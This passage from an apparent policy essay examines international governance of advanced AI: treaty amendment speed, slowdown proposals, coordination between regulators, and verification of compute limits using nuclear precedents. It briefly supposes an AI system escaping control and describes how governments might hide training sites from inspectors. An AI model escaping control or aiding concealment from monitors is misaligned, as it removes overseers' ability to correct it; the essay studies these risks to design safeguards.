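The Montreal Protocol avoids much of this delay with two procedures for changing its rules. To control a new chemical, members must adopt an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it. To tighten the limits on a chemical they already control, they can use an "adjustment", which binds every member six months after official notice, without ratification. If they cannot reach consensus on an adjustment, a two-thirds vote is enough, provided it includes majorities of both the developing and the industrialised countries.

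Members used adjustments almost at once. The 1987 text required industrialised countries to halve their use of the main ozone-depleting chemicals by the end of the century. In 1990 members required these countries to stop using them by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the date to 1996. In practice members have made adjustments by consensus, but a state has more reason to compromise when it knows the others can outvote it. Amendments are slower. The one that added hydrofluorocarbons, a group of refrigerants, took 26 months to come into force after members adopted it in 2016.

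For a limit on computing power, the difference between the two procedures would be large. If the threefold yearly trend continues, the computation needed for a given capability will fall by a factor of about 1.7 in six months and about 11 in 26 months. Members could allow for a six-month delay by setting the limit a little lower than they otherwise would, but allowing for a 26-month delay would require a limit low enough to prohibit a lot of harmless work.

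An adjustment would be less useful if computing power stopped being the right thing to limit. Chemists can identify and measure each ozone-depleting chemical, but a new training method might make a small training run as dangerous as a large one, and members would then need a different kind of rule. The agreement should therefore let the faster procedure cover a broad category, such as any method of making a model more capable, and not just one number.

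### The cost of a failed first attempt

A flagship body could discredit better plans if it collapsed publicly. Cihon and colleagues warn that if it survives without achieving anything, it may instead become "a blockade against better efforts". Governments that oppose stricter rules could say that an institution already exists, and its members and staff would have reasons to defend it.

Past failures give mixed evidence on how long such damage lasts. In 1946 the United States proposed an international authority to own or control the most dangerous nuclear work. The talks soon collapsed, and the IAEA, which opened in 1957, had much weaker powers. But the Cold War explains the delay and the weaker powers at least as well as the failed talks do. Governments founded the United Nations in 1945, before they had dissolved the League of Nations, and copied much of the League's structure. However,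 it took a world war to persuade them to try again, and a comparable disaster with HLMI might leave nobody able to do so.

Cihon and colleagues answer their own objection about brittleness by arguing that it "is not an inherent weakness of centralisation" and depends far more on design. They suggest review dates, expiry clauses, modular rules, and rules that state a principle without fixing the method. They think such approaches have often worked, but partly because of decentralisation, so those successes are not clear evidence that one central body could do as well.

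Principles stay relevant longer than numerical thresholds, but they are harder to enforce. A rule that developers must be able to shut down their systems would still apply if training methods changed, but inspectors might disagree about whether a company had complied. They could more easily agree on whether a training run had exceeded 10²⁴ FLOP. An HLMI agreement needs both, with the principles in the treaty and the thresholds somewhere members can change them quickly.

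### Buying time

Governments could also reduce the mismatch by slowing AI development while they negotiate. In July 2026 about 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that society may need "the option to buy time", and that competition discourages every company and country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support international work on the technical and governance tools needed to set the pace of AI development.

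The signatories weren't calling for an immediate slowdown, but for tools that Fortune (2026) described as a means of slowing development if that ever became necessary. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that OpenAI had helped shape the wording and that Altman had discussed the "need" for a slowdown with White House officials. Support from rival companies suggests that they would accept a restraint that applied to all of them. But the tools would take time to develop too, and two months later the government that the signatories had asked for help rejected international control of AI.

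In September, Amodei went further and argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that capabilities should advance slowly enough for risk prevention to keep up. His November sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), proposes American legislation but rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. Under the plan, developers would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help build the next one. The wait would apply only to models much more capable than earlier ones, and a government agency could lengthen it substantially.

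The wait would not delay progress by much, because researchers could keep working with the best model already in use. Gould and Bostock (2026) calculated in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months. Lifland (2026) estimated in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that the proposed 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the full automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Both estimates come from models by the same forecasting group, so they are not independent.

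Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a 14-day wait. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) criticises this wait as hopelessly short. Gould and Bostock estimate its effect at 37 days if it applied throughout. Anthropic's six-week delay to its next training run matters even less, because its other research continued. Lifland used a model to estimate the gain from that delay at two or three days, though he thinks this is a slight underestimate.

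Four months is half the length of the 1947 tariff round and about a tenth of the time it took to found the IAEA. It would also use up most of a six-month lead over China. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, and that the United States could not sustain this alone. He wants the United States to pause AI research first, to gain time and show China that it is serious, and then negotiate. If China were determined to race anyway, he would have the United States resume research as slowly as it could without losing.

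A waiting period is still useful preparation for an international agreement. The United States would need an agency that could identify a significantly stronger model and stop a company from using it, and enforcing a treaty would require the same ability. If China created a similar agency, the two governments could lengthen their waiting periods together, without either giving up its lead.

### Founding terms that allow for speed

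States can use *provisional application* to follow an agreement before it formally binds them, rather than waiting for ratification. Syria did this after a nerve gas attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people in August 2013. It joined the chemical weapons treaty on 14 September and promised to apply it at once. Inspectors arrived on 1 October, two weeks before the treaty took effect for Syria. They could move quickly because the OPCW already existed. They later found gaps in what Syria had declared.

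An HLMI agreement could likewise apply its training limit provisionally from the day of signature, while governments hired inspectors and sought ratification. A state can usually end provisional application just by giving notice, so the limit would be a weak long-term commitment until ratification. An American president could promise only what existing law allowed, and might need Congress to pass a domestic limit first.

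*Technical annexes* would let members update details without reopening the treaty. The annexes could hold the training limits, the list of chips that count towards them and the required tests, while the treaty kept the basic prohibition and the voting rules. Shipping regulators learned from experience to make technical updates easier. Between 1966 and 1973 they adopted several sets of amendments to the main treaty on safety at sea, but none won enough acceptances to take effect. Under the 1974 version, most technical changes take effect on a set date unless enough states object.

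Changing a treaty can still be slow under a simplified procedure. After attackers used a Novichok nerve agent in the English city of Salisbury in March 2018, states used such a procedure to add that family of chemicals to the chemical weapons treaty's list. The change came into force 27 months after the attack.

The United States and China would be very unlikely to let a majority of other countries rewrite a limit that mainly binds them. The treaty could allow a majority to lower the limit, but no faster than methods improve. After a threefold improvement, cutting the limit to a third keeps the same systems out of reach, so it requires no new concession. Any larger cut, and any increase, would need the consent of both powers.

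*Sunset clauses* make rules expire unless members renew them, which forces a review but can end a working agreement. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty had an initial term of 25 years, and in 1995 its members extended it indefinitely. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026 with no treaty to replace it. If an HLMI limit expired like this, whoever was readiest to race would benefit most. The basic limit should therefore have no end date. Expiry dates work better for the detailed numbers, provided that a stricter number automatically applies if members can't agree on a new one.

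*Emergency powers* would cover events too fast for any vote, such as the escape of a capable system. The head of the World Health Organization can declare an international health emergency and issue non-binding recommendations, which lapse after three months unless renewed. But the head of an HLMI body would need the power to order a halt to large training runs. The draft treaty's director could in effect do this by tightening the limits for up to thirty days.

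Halting training over a false alarm would be expensive but bearable. At 2025 prices, 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips cost about $3 billion, so if they last five years, leaving them idle for a month would waste about $50 million. The loss would be smaller if the owner used them to run existing models, and a halt that applied to everyone would not change who was ahead.

The harder choice is what happens when the thirty days end. If the halt lapses unless the Council renews it, the United States or China could end it alone by refusing to renew it. If the halt continues until the Council lifts it, either could prolong it to hold back a rival. A workable compromise would let a majority of members extend the halt once, for another thirty days, after independent experts publish their assessment of the danger. Both powers would have to agree to any longer halt.

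## Do the rules need a single coordinator?

An emergency halt works only if developers know whose order to obey. If one body tells a company to stop a training run and another with an equal claim to authority tells it to carry on, the company will probably follow the order it prefers. Policy coordination means making the rules and actions of different bodies fit together and fill gaps. It can be quite loose for everyday uses of AI, as supporters of polycentric governance argue, but a few decisions about HLMI, such as an emergency halt, need tighter coordination.

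### When two bodies disagree

Governments already set different thresholds for applying special rules to AI models. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP, while California's 2025 frontier AI law starts at 10²⁶. A model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP therefore brings its developer extra obligations in the EU but not in California. The US federal government chooses its "covered frontier models" through a classified process, according to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), so outsiders can't easily compare its threshold with the others.

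These differences do little harm where the rules overlap. A company that sells in both Europe and California has to follow both sets of rules, so the stricter threshold applies. But if two bodies set different limits on training in different countries, developers under the looser limit could pull ahead.

Two bodies with the same compute threshold also need the same method of counting, or they can reach different decisions about the same project. Suppose both forbid training above 10²⁴ FLOP. A developer uses 6 × 10²³ FLOP to generate artificial training data with an existing model, and the same amount again to train a new model on it. A body that counts both steps gets 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP and forbids the project, while a body that counts only the second step allows it.

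Having several bodies is much less of a problem for incident reporting, because a duplicate report does no harm. The danger is that each body learns of only some incidents. The EU's code of practice asks developers of the most capable models to report the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) within five days. California's law, as passed, requires a report of such a theft only if it leads to death or injury. If similar thefts took place in two countries and each regulator heard about only one, neither would notice the pattern.

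A common form and a duty to forward reports would solve most of this. The OECD and the Global Partnership on AI are working on a shared reporting framework, which could grow into an international response centre, according to Digital Watch's *Policymaker’s Guide to International AI Safety Coordination*.

Mutual acceptance of safety tests saves developers from repeating tests in every country, but it also spreads mistakes. Aviation regulators around the world largely relied on the American regulator's approval of the Boeing 737 MAX, and the American regulator had left much of the checking to Boeing. Two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. European regulators then insisted on their own review and let the aircraft fly again ten weeks after the Americans did.

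If a pass from any one institute counted everywhere, developers could also keep applying until they got one. If each of ten institutes had a 10% chance of wrongly passing a dangerous model, and their errors were independent, the chance that at least one would pass it would be 65%. OECD countries avoid this problem when they regulate chemicals. Since 1981, they have accepted one another's laboratory results if the tests followed agreed methods, but each country decides for itself whether a chemical is safe enough. Institutes that test AI could share results in the same way. However, one body would have to make the final decision on whether a developer may train a more powerful system, because refusing permission in one country would not protect it from a system trained in another.

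The power to stop a training run is the hardest to divide between bodies. Suppose two bodies each recognise 90% of dangerous runs and wrongly object to 5% of harmless ones, and their errors are independent.

| Who can order a halt | Dangerous runs stopped | Harmless runs stopped |
|---|---|---|
| One body alone | 90% | 5% |
| Either of two bodies | 99% | 9.75% |
| Two bodies, only if they agree | 81% | 0.25% |

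On these figures, letting either body order a halt is the safest arrangement, so accuracy alone does not justify a single authority. The grounding of the 737 MAX gives some support to this view. China grounded the aircraft the day after the second crash, Europe a day later and the United States a day after that. Passengers in China and Europe were safer because their regulators did not have to wait for the American regulator to act.

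But each of those regulators controlled its own airspace. A government can't keep out the effects of an HLMI that escapes control abroad, and if it halted only its own developers, their rivals would gain time. Several bodies should therefore be able to raise the alarm, but one recognised authority has to issue the order to halt so that it binds every developer at once.

### One treaty's solution, another's problem

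Hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs) are the classic case of two treaties working against each other. They don't damage the ozone layer, so the Montreal Protocol encouraged companies to use them in place of the chemicals it was phasing out, and its fund helped factories in poorer countries to switch. But the most common HFC traps more than a thousand times as much heat over a century as the same weight of carbon dioxide. In 1997 negotiators of the Kyoto Protocol listed HFCs among the gases that industrialised countries had to limit, but the Montreal Protocol continued to encourage their use for the next 19 years.

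The climate regime caused a similar problem in return. One HFC is a by-product of making a refrigerant that the Montreal Protocol was phasing out. Under the Kyoto Protocol, factories in developing countries could destroy the by-product and sell credits for far more than the destruction cost. Some appear to have made more of the refrigerant just to earn more credits.

In 2009 two island states, Micronesia and Mauritius, proposed cutting HFCs under the Montreal Protocol. India, China and others objected that the gases belonged in the climate talks. The deadlock eased after Presidents Obama and Xi agreed in 2013 to work together on the issue, and in October 2016 the Montreal Protocol's members adopted the Kigali Amendment. (Cihon and colleagues give the year as 2015.) Some developing countries don't have to freeze their use of HFCs until 2028.

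Governments solved the problem by assigning the gases to the treaty with the better tools for controlling them. They did not merge the two treaties or place a coordinator above them. The case therefore supports giving each task clearly to one body, but it does not show that the same body should handle every task. A delay of many years would still be unacceptable for HLMI.

Policies on computing power could conflict in a similar way. The UN General Assembly wants to build developing countries' capacity in high-performance computing, while the draft treaty on superintelligence would require monitoring of all but the smallest clusters of AI chips. Without coordination, a development agency could pay for a data centre that inspectors then had to close.

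### How trade rules came together

World trade has the most coherent rules of any large field of international cooperation. Under the most-favoured-nation principle, a member of the World Trade Organization (WTO) that offers better terms to one trading partner must normally offer them to every other member. Cihon and colleagues credit the WTO with making such principles the foundation of trade and with influencing other fields. For example, negotiators of environmental treaties have avoided trade measures, and even discussion of them, for fear of conflicting with WTO rules.

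This "chilling" effect is hard to measure, because nobody can count the proposals that negotiators never made. It may also rest on an exaggerated fear, since no WTO member has brought a case against the Montreal Protocol's trade restrictions. But it could weaken an HLMI agreement if negotiators hesitated to deny chips to non-members. A powerful HLMI authority could have the same effect, for example by making health regulators reluctant to write their own rules for medical AI.

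Trade history also offers the best evidence that coherence can develop without a central plan. In 1979 governments added separate codes on subjects such as subsidies and product standards to the provisional tariff agreement of 1947. Each code bound only the countries that signed it, but most became compulsory for all members when the WTO opened in 1995. Cihon and colleagues call this self-organisation, but note that forum shopping and inaction prevailed for many years first.

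Trade governance was only partly self-organised, because the 1947 General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade gave governments shared principles and a regular place to negotiate. HLMI has no comparable agreement. But a central organisation does not guarantee that rules will stay coherent. The WTO's appeals body stopped hearing cases in December 2019 because the United States had blocked the appointment of new judges.

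### What coordinates AI today

Four existing arrangements come closest to coordinating rules on advanced AI, though none has the job of limiting HLMI.

| Arrangement | Who belongs | What it can do | Links to the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel | 40 experts, serving in a personal capacity | Assess existing research and report each year | Must present its report to the Global Dialogue |
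| UN Global Dialogue | All UN members, with companies and civil society taking part | Hold a discussion of up to two days each year | Receives the panel's report |
| Network of AI safety institutes | Bodies from nine countries and the EU, but not China | Publish voluntary guidance on testing | Includes the EU and cites its code of practice |
| EU AI Act | 27 member states, with rules for any company offering models there | Evaluate models, restrict their sale and impose fines | The EU's AI Office takes part in the network |

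The limits on the two UN bodies are deliberate. Member states confined both to non-military AI and asked for "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" reports in the founding resolution, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025). In its first report, in July 2026, the panel warned that by the time evidence of a danger is clear, it may be too late to act. Tanner and colleagues explain that the panel's co-chairs still declined to recommend policies because they thought doing so would politicise the evidence. That restraint probably makes the panel more credible to rival governments, but it means someone else has to turn its findings into rules.

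The Dialogue is not yet in a position to act as a single coordinator. In written submissions before its first meeting, only governments ranked help for countries with less AI capacity first, while most other groups put safety first. EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026) finds that participants said very little about which forum should keep AI from endangering peace or security. The co-chairs of the next meeting, on 3–4 May 2027, have to seek "common understandings" on priorities, but views still differ on the "scope, priorities and institutional forms" of AI governance, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026). The General Assembly may then decide whether the panel and the Dialogue continue.

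At the first meeting, participants proposed a "Dialogue of Dialogues" to link existing initiatives. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) argues that this can't counter the technological dominance of the United States and China, the two powers an HLMI agreement needs most, but could strengthen the collective position of other countries.

The institutes have more technical knowledge but little authority. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that Britain's institute can't compel a company to share a model and relies on goodwill. Germany decided in June to found an institute, but Wählisch (2026) notes in *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries* that it has yet to settle what happens when its researchers discover a serious risk.

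*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), the first joint guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, shows that the network's members are far from accepting one another's verdicts. It covers tests that a computer can grade, mostly of a model's abilities. It warns that evaluators can badly misjudge a model if they don't draw out its full abilities, so two competent institutes could reach different results for the same system. It leaves out tests of AI agents, tests of how a model tends to behave, and the interpretation of results. An HLMI agreement would need all three, since a regulator can't use a score without knowing whether it indicates danger. The network plans to work on agents next, according to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

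Only the EU can enforce its decisions, and mainly by controlling access to its own market. The AI Act exempts military systems and research before release. A company in California that trained an HLMI and kept it for internal use could therefore fall largely outside the Act.

Coordination can fail inside a single government too, so placing several offices under one authority doesn't by itself make them work together. An American executive order of June 2026 lets developers voluntarily give the government up to 30 days' access to a model before release. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the American member of the network, has separate agreements to test models before release. Tanner and colleagues could not tell whether the two arrangements would connect.

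### What agreement in documents can show

Turbov's finding that international bodies are converging on their priorities for AI gives a more optimistic picture of the existing system. It comes from a study of 1,041 policy documents, which span a decade and come from what Turbov counts as nine major bodies, including the UN, the OECD, NATO, the African Union and the G20. Turbov and other researchers at Cambridge had expected the rivalry between the United States and China to make these bodies' priorities diverge.

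The bodies still disagreed about methods. On transparency, for example, the African Union wants explanations that make sense in local cultures, while the G20 relies on common principles that members can apply in different ways. Turbov calls such methods functionally equivalent because each lets people examine and contest decisions made with AI. On this view, governments can cooperate without adopting identical rules. Turbov also expects the convergence to last, because the bodies reached it independently while facing similar problems, rather than through a negotiated deal that could collapse.

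The nine documents are probably not independent, because many of the same governments belong to several of these bodies and the bodies borrow from one another. Turbov's own example is the OECD's 2019 AI principles, which the G20 endorsed and many national strategies cite. The documents may therefore reflect far fewer than nine separate judgements. Turbov also gives no figure for how closely they agree.

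Even strong agreement on goals would be weak evidence that governments would accept binding limits. A government can endorse accountability without changing its plans, whereas a limit on training might make it lose a lead. Nor would two training limits that differ tenfold be functionally equivalent, because they would not have the same result. A better test would be to search the documents for commitments that require governments to give something up, such as numerical limits, rights of inspection or penalties, and then check whether governments had carried them out.

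### Monitoring conflict, coordination and gaps

For the monitoring they recommend, Cihon and colleagues suggest asking three questions about the separate bodies:

- *Conflict:* do the bodies' rules and goals contradict one another?
- *Coordination:* are the bodies taking steps to support one another's work?
- *Catalyst:* are they organising themselves to fill gaps before problems grow?

Monitors would survey experts and officials, map which institutions cite one another, and use language software to find contradictions between texts. The OECD's AI observatory or a UN coordinating board could review the results regularly, so that governments could decide whether to centralise further.

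HLMI governance would score low on conflict, but only because it has almost no binding rules that could contradict one another. The institutes and the EU coordinate better with one another than with the UN bodies, and China is outside the network. HLMI governance does worst on the catalyst question, because no treaty has filled the gap in international law on HLMI that existed in 2020.

Language software would probably miss a gap in the rules, because a missing rule leaves no text to compare. Monitors should list the decisions that need to be made and check who has the authority to make each one. For HLMI, no international body can now set a binding training threshold or order a halt. Reviews would also have to be frequent. METR's latest estimate is that the length of the tasks AI can complete, mostly in software, doubles every 3.6 months. At that rate, it would grow about tenfold in the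 year between two reports from the UN panel.

### Dividing the authority

The central authority should have a narrow mandate. It would set the training threshold and the method of counting, decide what test results a developer needs before going further, and issue stop orders. A narrow mandate would reduce the risk of discouraging other regulators from acting, and it would leave governments less to negotiate before the authority could open.

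Other bodies would keep the right to raise an alarm. If a national institute reported a dangerous training run, the authority could have 24 hours to order a halt or explain publicly why it had not. If two bodies claimed responsibility for a question about training, the stricter rule would apply until the authority decided between them. Governments would then gain nothing by prolonging the kind of argument that delayed action on HFCs.

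The authority would have formal links to institutions it doesn't control. Development banks and UN agencies would notify the authority before paying for a large computing cluster. The UN panel could report that a threshold no longer matched the science without prescribing a new one, and the authority would have to reply within a fixed time. But the panel could not assess a military HLMI project unless the General Assembly widened its mandate.

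The WTO relies on another body's food safety standards instead of writing its own. If a country's import rules follow the standards of the Codex Alimentarius, an international food standards body, WTO law presumes that the rules are acceptable. An HLMI authority could similarly presume that a test was sound if the test followed the network's methods.

The network's meetings would become more political if its methods had legal force, as Codex meetings did after 1995. *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), from CAISI's parent agency NIST, already describes countering "authoritarian influence" as one aim of American participation. China would be unlikely to accept tests from a network with that aim and no Chinese member. Chinese evaluators would therefore need an equal part in writing the methods before the authority relied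 on them.

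## Could the body detect violations, and who would control it?

A central authority can enforce a limit on training only if it detects violations and its members act on them. Otherwise, how many states join, how strict the rules are and how quickly members can amend them matter little, because a government that expects to cheat unnoticed risks little by signing.

Deterrence requires both detecting violations and punishing them. Suppose inspectors would catch 95% of violations in time, but members would respond to only half of those. A government that cheated would then face a 47.5% chance of being punished. That would deter it only if it had at least slightly less to gain from cheating than to lose from punishment.

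### What a checker would need

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the task into four claims that inspectors must confirm: the developer used its chips as it declared, its models and data have the properties the rules require, no known data centre did undeclared work, and nobody has a hidden data centre. Cheats will break the rules wherever violations are hardest to detect. If inspectors would catch 99% of violations at declared sites and 50% at hidden ones, cheats will use hidden sites, and inspectors will catch only 50% of violations.

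Verification starts with a declared limit that inspectors can measure, such as a cap on the number of operations used in training. Developers would declare each large training run, including its data and code. Baker and colleagues caution that even a perfectly verified technical rule might not prevent the danger that prompted it.

A register of large chip clusters would show inspectors where to look. New chips would be easier to track than existing ones because very few companies make them or their essential components. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) point out in *How to Catch a GPU* that only three companies produce the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. Inspectors could follow each new chip from the factory to a registered data centre.

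Chips that companies already own are harder to find. The research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to their owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of the others but would still leave around a million unaccounted for. Knowing who owns a chip also doesn't reveal where it is. Epoch AI had matched only 15% of the chips to specific data centres, although it looked only for large data centres.

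Inspectors would also need evidence of what the chips were used for, since a registered data centre could be serving customers or training a forbidden model. In one method, the developer saves records of its work, and inspectors rerun randomly chosen parts on computers that both sides trust. If the results match, the developer probably did the work it declared. Inspectors can then use power meters to check whether it did anything else. If the declared work accounts for only 70% of the electricity, the developer has to explain the rest.

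*Inspection rights* would let inspectors install such equipment, count chips and interview staff. These rights should include short-notice visits to undeclared sites, because a violator could otherwise avoid inspection of a data centre by leaving it off the register.

Finally, someone needs the authority to decide the facts by a deadline. A 5% gap in the electricity record could come from a secret training run, a faulty meter or poor bookkeeping. Without that authority, a developer that is training in secret can continue while governments argue about the cause.

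### Which methods work now

Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent layers of verification. Three rely on people and could start with little preparation, while the other three rely on equipment that still needs development.

| Method | What it can reveal | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence | Violations of any kind, including hidden sites | Usable now, but nobody knows how well they would work |
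| Physical inspection | Which chips are at a site and whether they are switched off | Usable now, but intrusive and labour-intensive |
| Devices that read traffic between chips | What work the chips are doing | Could be added to some existing chips; technical problems remain |
| Power meters and reruns of declared work | Whether the declared work accounts for all the computing | Could be added to existing chips; technical problems remain |
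| Security features inside chips | The most detailed record of use | Some exist, but insecure chips might need replacing |

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) classes on-site inspection as an established but invasive way to check where chips are, and audits of the computing power that cloud companies provide to customers as a novel one. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) also describes physical inspection as ready for use, but unable to provide continuous monitoring. At full speed, 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips could reach the draft superintelligence treaty's ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP in under three hours, so inspectors who visited monthly would need reliable records of what the chips had done between visits.

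Baker and colleagues expect progress on the equipment to depend on funding, pilot projects and attempts by experts to defeat the proposed devices, but their summary gives no date for when it might be ready. Equipment that fits existing chips could probably be used sooner than security features that manufacturers must design into new ones. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording all traffic between a data centre and the outside world, which would avoid monitoring each chip separately. This method would provide evidence about known data centres but would not find hidden ones.

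If HLMI is only a few years away, an agreement would have to begin with the methods available now. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) argues that greater access, such as physical inspections, can often make up for missing technology. If neither side trusted the monitoring, both could switch off their chips and let each other's inspectors confirm it. *The Closing Window* (2026) calls this a last resort, because it would also end the income from running existing models.

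Suppose each of the six layers had an independent 40% chance of exposing a violation. All six together would expose about 95% of violations, but the three that rely on people rather than the missing equipment would expose only about 78%. If every exposed violation were punished, a 78% detection rate would deter governments that stood to gain up to about 3.6 times what they would lose if caught. A 95% rate would deter those that stood to gain up to about 20 times as much as they would lose. Real layers would be less independent, since a government that frightened its engineers into silence would weaken both whistleblowing and interviews.

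### How small a hidden project could be

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that hidden sites are the part of the problem most likely to become unmanageable. They reviewed eight proposals and found that these dealt mostly with monitoring known chips. The table gives their description of what different sites look like and the time each site would need, at full speed, to reach two proposed compute ceilings. The draft superintelligence treaty uses 10²⁴ FLOP, and two other proposals use 10²⁷.

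| H100 chips or equivalent | What an outsider might notice | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Nothing distinctive; the site fits in a 12-metre container | 4 months | Over 300 years |
| 1,000 | Cooling units like those on hospitals and hotels | 12 days | 32 years |
| 10,000 | Unusually large cooling equipment for the size of the building | 1 day | 3 years |
| 100,000 | A very large site that is difficult to conceal | 3 hours | 4 months |

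Analysts can use satellite images to find most sites with 10,000 or more chips, provided no one has tried to hide them. In one test, a program that searched such images found every data centre above 10 megawatts, roughly the power that 10,000 chips use, but missed all four smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten think that if a government tries to conceal its chips, outsiders can't rule out a hidden site with 10,000 to 100,000 of them.

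Satellites are much better suited to enforcing the higher ceiling of 10²⁷ FLOP than the draft treaty's lower limit. A hidden site too small for them to find would take years to reach the higher ceiling, but a site in a shipping container could break the treaty's limit in four months. However, the higher ceiling would also permit much more capable systems, so a limit that is easier to check isn't necessarily safer.

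Better algorithms gradually remove this protection. If the computation needed for a given capability keeps falling to a third each year, a project that needs 10,000 chips today will need 1,000 in about two years and 100 in a little over four. Faster chips would shorten those times. New training methods that need little communication between sites could also let a developer replace one large data centre with many small ones, or use ordinary consumer hardware.

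*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) warns that researchers could develop better algorithms in small, unmonitored data centres. Inspectors could still stop anyone from using those algorithms in large, monitored ones, which would limit the damage as long as dangerous training needed a large site. Controls on compute are therefore most useful in the first few years of an agreement. They would gain time but could not restrain HLMI indefinitely.

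### The Baruch Plan

In March 1946, a US government committee led by Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal concluded that inspection could not control atomic energy, because states could too easily turn peaceful facilities into weapons plants. The committee proposed an international Atomic Development Authority that would own the world's uranium and plutonium and run every dangerous facility itself. The authority would spread its plants among several countries so that no state would gain a decisive advantage if the arrangement collapsed.

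Bernard Baruch, a financier who represented the United States on the new UN Atomic Energy Commission, presented a tougher version on 14 June. It left more of the industry to private companies and promised "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for violations, which no country could veto. It would begin with a survey of uranium, including Soviet resources, and the United States would give up its bombs only at the end.

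Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. States would ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months, each state would punish its own violators, and the veto would remain. The United States would have had to disarm without any international check on whether others were building bombs.

The Soviet Union had several reasons to refuse Baruch's terms. Bertrand Goldschmidt, who advised the French delegation, writes in *A forerunner of the NPT?* that Soviet leaders relied on secrecy to protect their military and industrial sites from atomic attack, and that they had made the veto a condition of joining the United Nations. Only Poland supported the Soviet Union on the twelve-member Commission, so a body that decided by majority would probably have sided with Washington.

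Stalin also wanted his own bomb and had begun a crash programme to build it in August 1945. Gromyko said forty years later that Stalin would not have given up the bomb and "well understood that Truman would not give up atomic weapons", according to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*. The Commission approved Baruch's proposals in late December 1946 by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The Soviet veto on the Security Council then stopped the plan.

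In June 1947 Gromyko offered a compromise in which states would keep their nuclear facilities, and an international commission would inspect them regularly and investigate suspected violations. Goldschmidt thought this closely resembled the system that states adopted two decades later. But Western experts were by then convinced that inspection without ownership was too weak, and the UN Atomic Energy Commission declared a deadlock in May 1948, after more than 200 meetings.

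Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, conclude that the Baruch Plan faced so many obstacles that better policymaking would probably not have saved it. Whichever side revealed or surrendered something first would have been vulnerable if the other then withdrew. The Soviet Union would have seen monitoring thorough enough to reassure the United States as a threat to its own survival. Zaidi and Dafoe consider the argument over the veto a distraction, since other states could have responded to a serious violation, even by going to war, regardless of how the Security Council voted.

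Zaidi and Dafoe do find some encouragement in the fact that a proposal that would normally seem extreme became official American policy. Both sceptics and idealists supported it, though their support was "tenuous and fleeting". Zaidi and Dafoe also caution that this is a single case and that historians know much less about Soviet decisions than American ones.

An HLMI agreement could avoid Baruch's mistake over the order of steps by having the United States and China register their chips and admit inspectors in matched stages, so that neither has to reveal everything before the other gives anything up. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) cites a similar lesson, that rivals are unlikely to see a proposal as fair if it locks in one country's technological lead.

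### What nuclear inspectors have found and missed

The Non-Proliferation Treaty gives states access to peaceful nuclear technology in return for renouncing nuclear weapons. These states declare their nuclear material to the IAEA, whose inspectors check the accounts, measure samples, and use seals and cameras to monitor stores between visits. The agency's 35-state board decides whether a country has broken its obligations and can report it to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a penalty.

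Nuclear inspectors have been good at checking what states declare. In 1992 North Korea said it had separated a small amount of plutonium once. Samples indicated it had done so several times, and the International Atomic Energy Agency asked to see two suspected waste sites. North Korea refused, and the agency reported North Korea to the Security Council. The inspectors had detected the violation, but other governments failed to stop North Korea from building a bomb.

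The agency has been much worse at finding undeclared sites. It missed Iraq's secret programme before 1991 and Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz, which an exile group revealed in 2002. American and British intelligence uncovered Libya's weapons programme in 2003, and the agency learned of a Syrian reactor only after Israel bombed it in 2007. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the same weakness with chips, since monitoring known sites is much easier than finding hidden ones.

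Even so, nuclear weapons spread far less than people had feared. *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024) cites President Kennedy's warning that 15 to 25 countries might have them by the 1970s. Only ten countries have built them, and one of those, South Africa, gave them up. Inspection helped, but so did American security guarantees, export controls and the cost of building a bomb.

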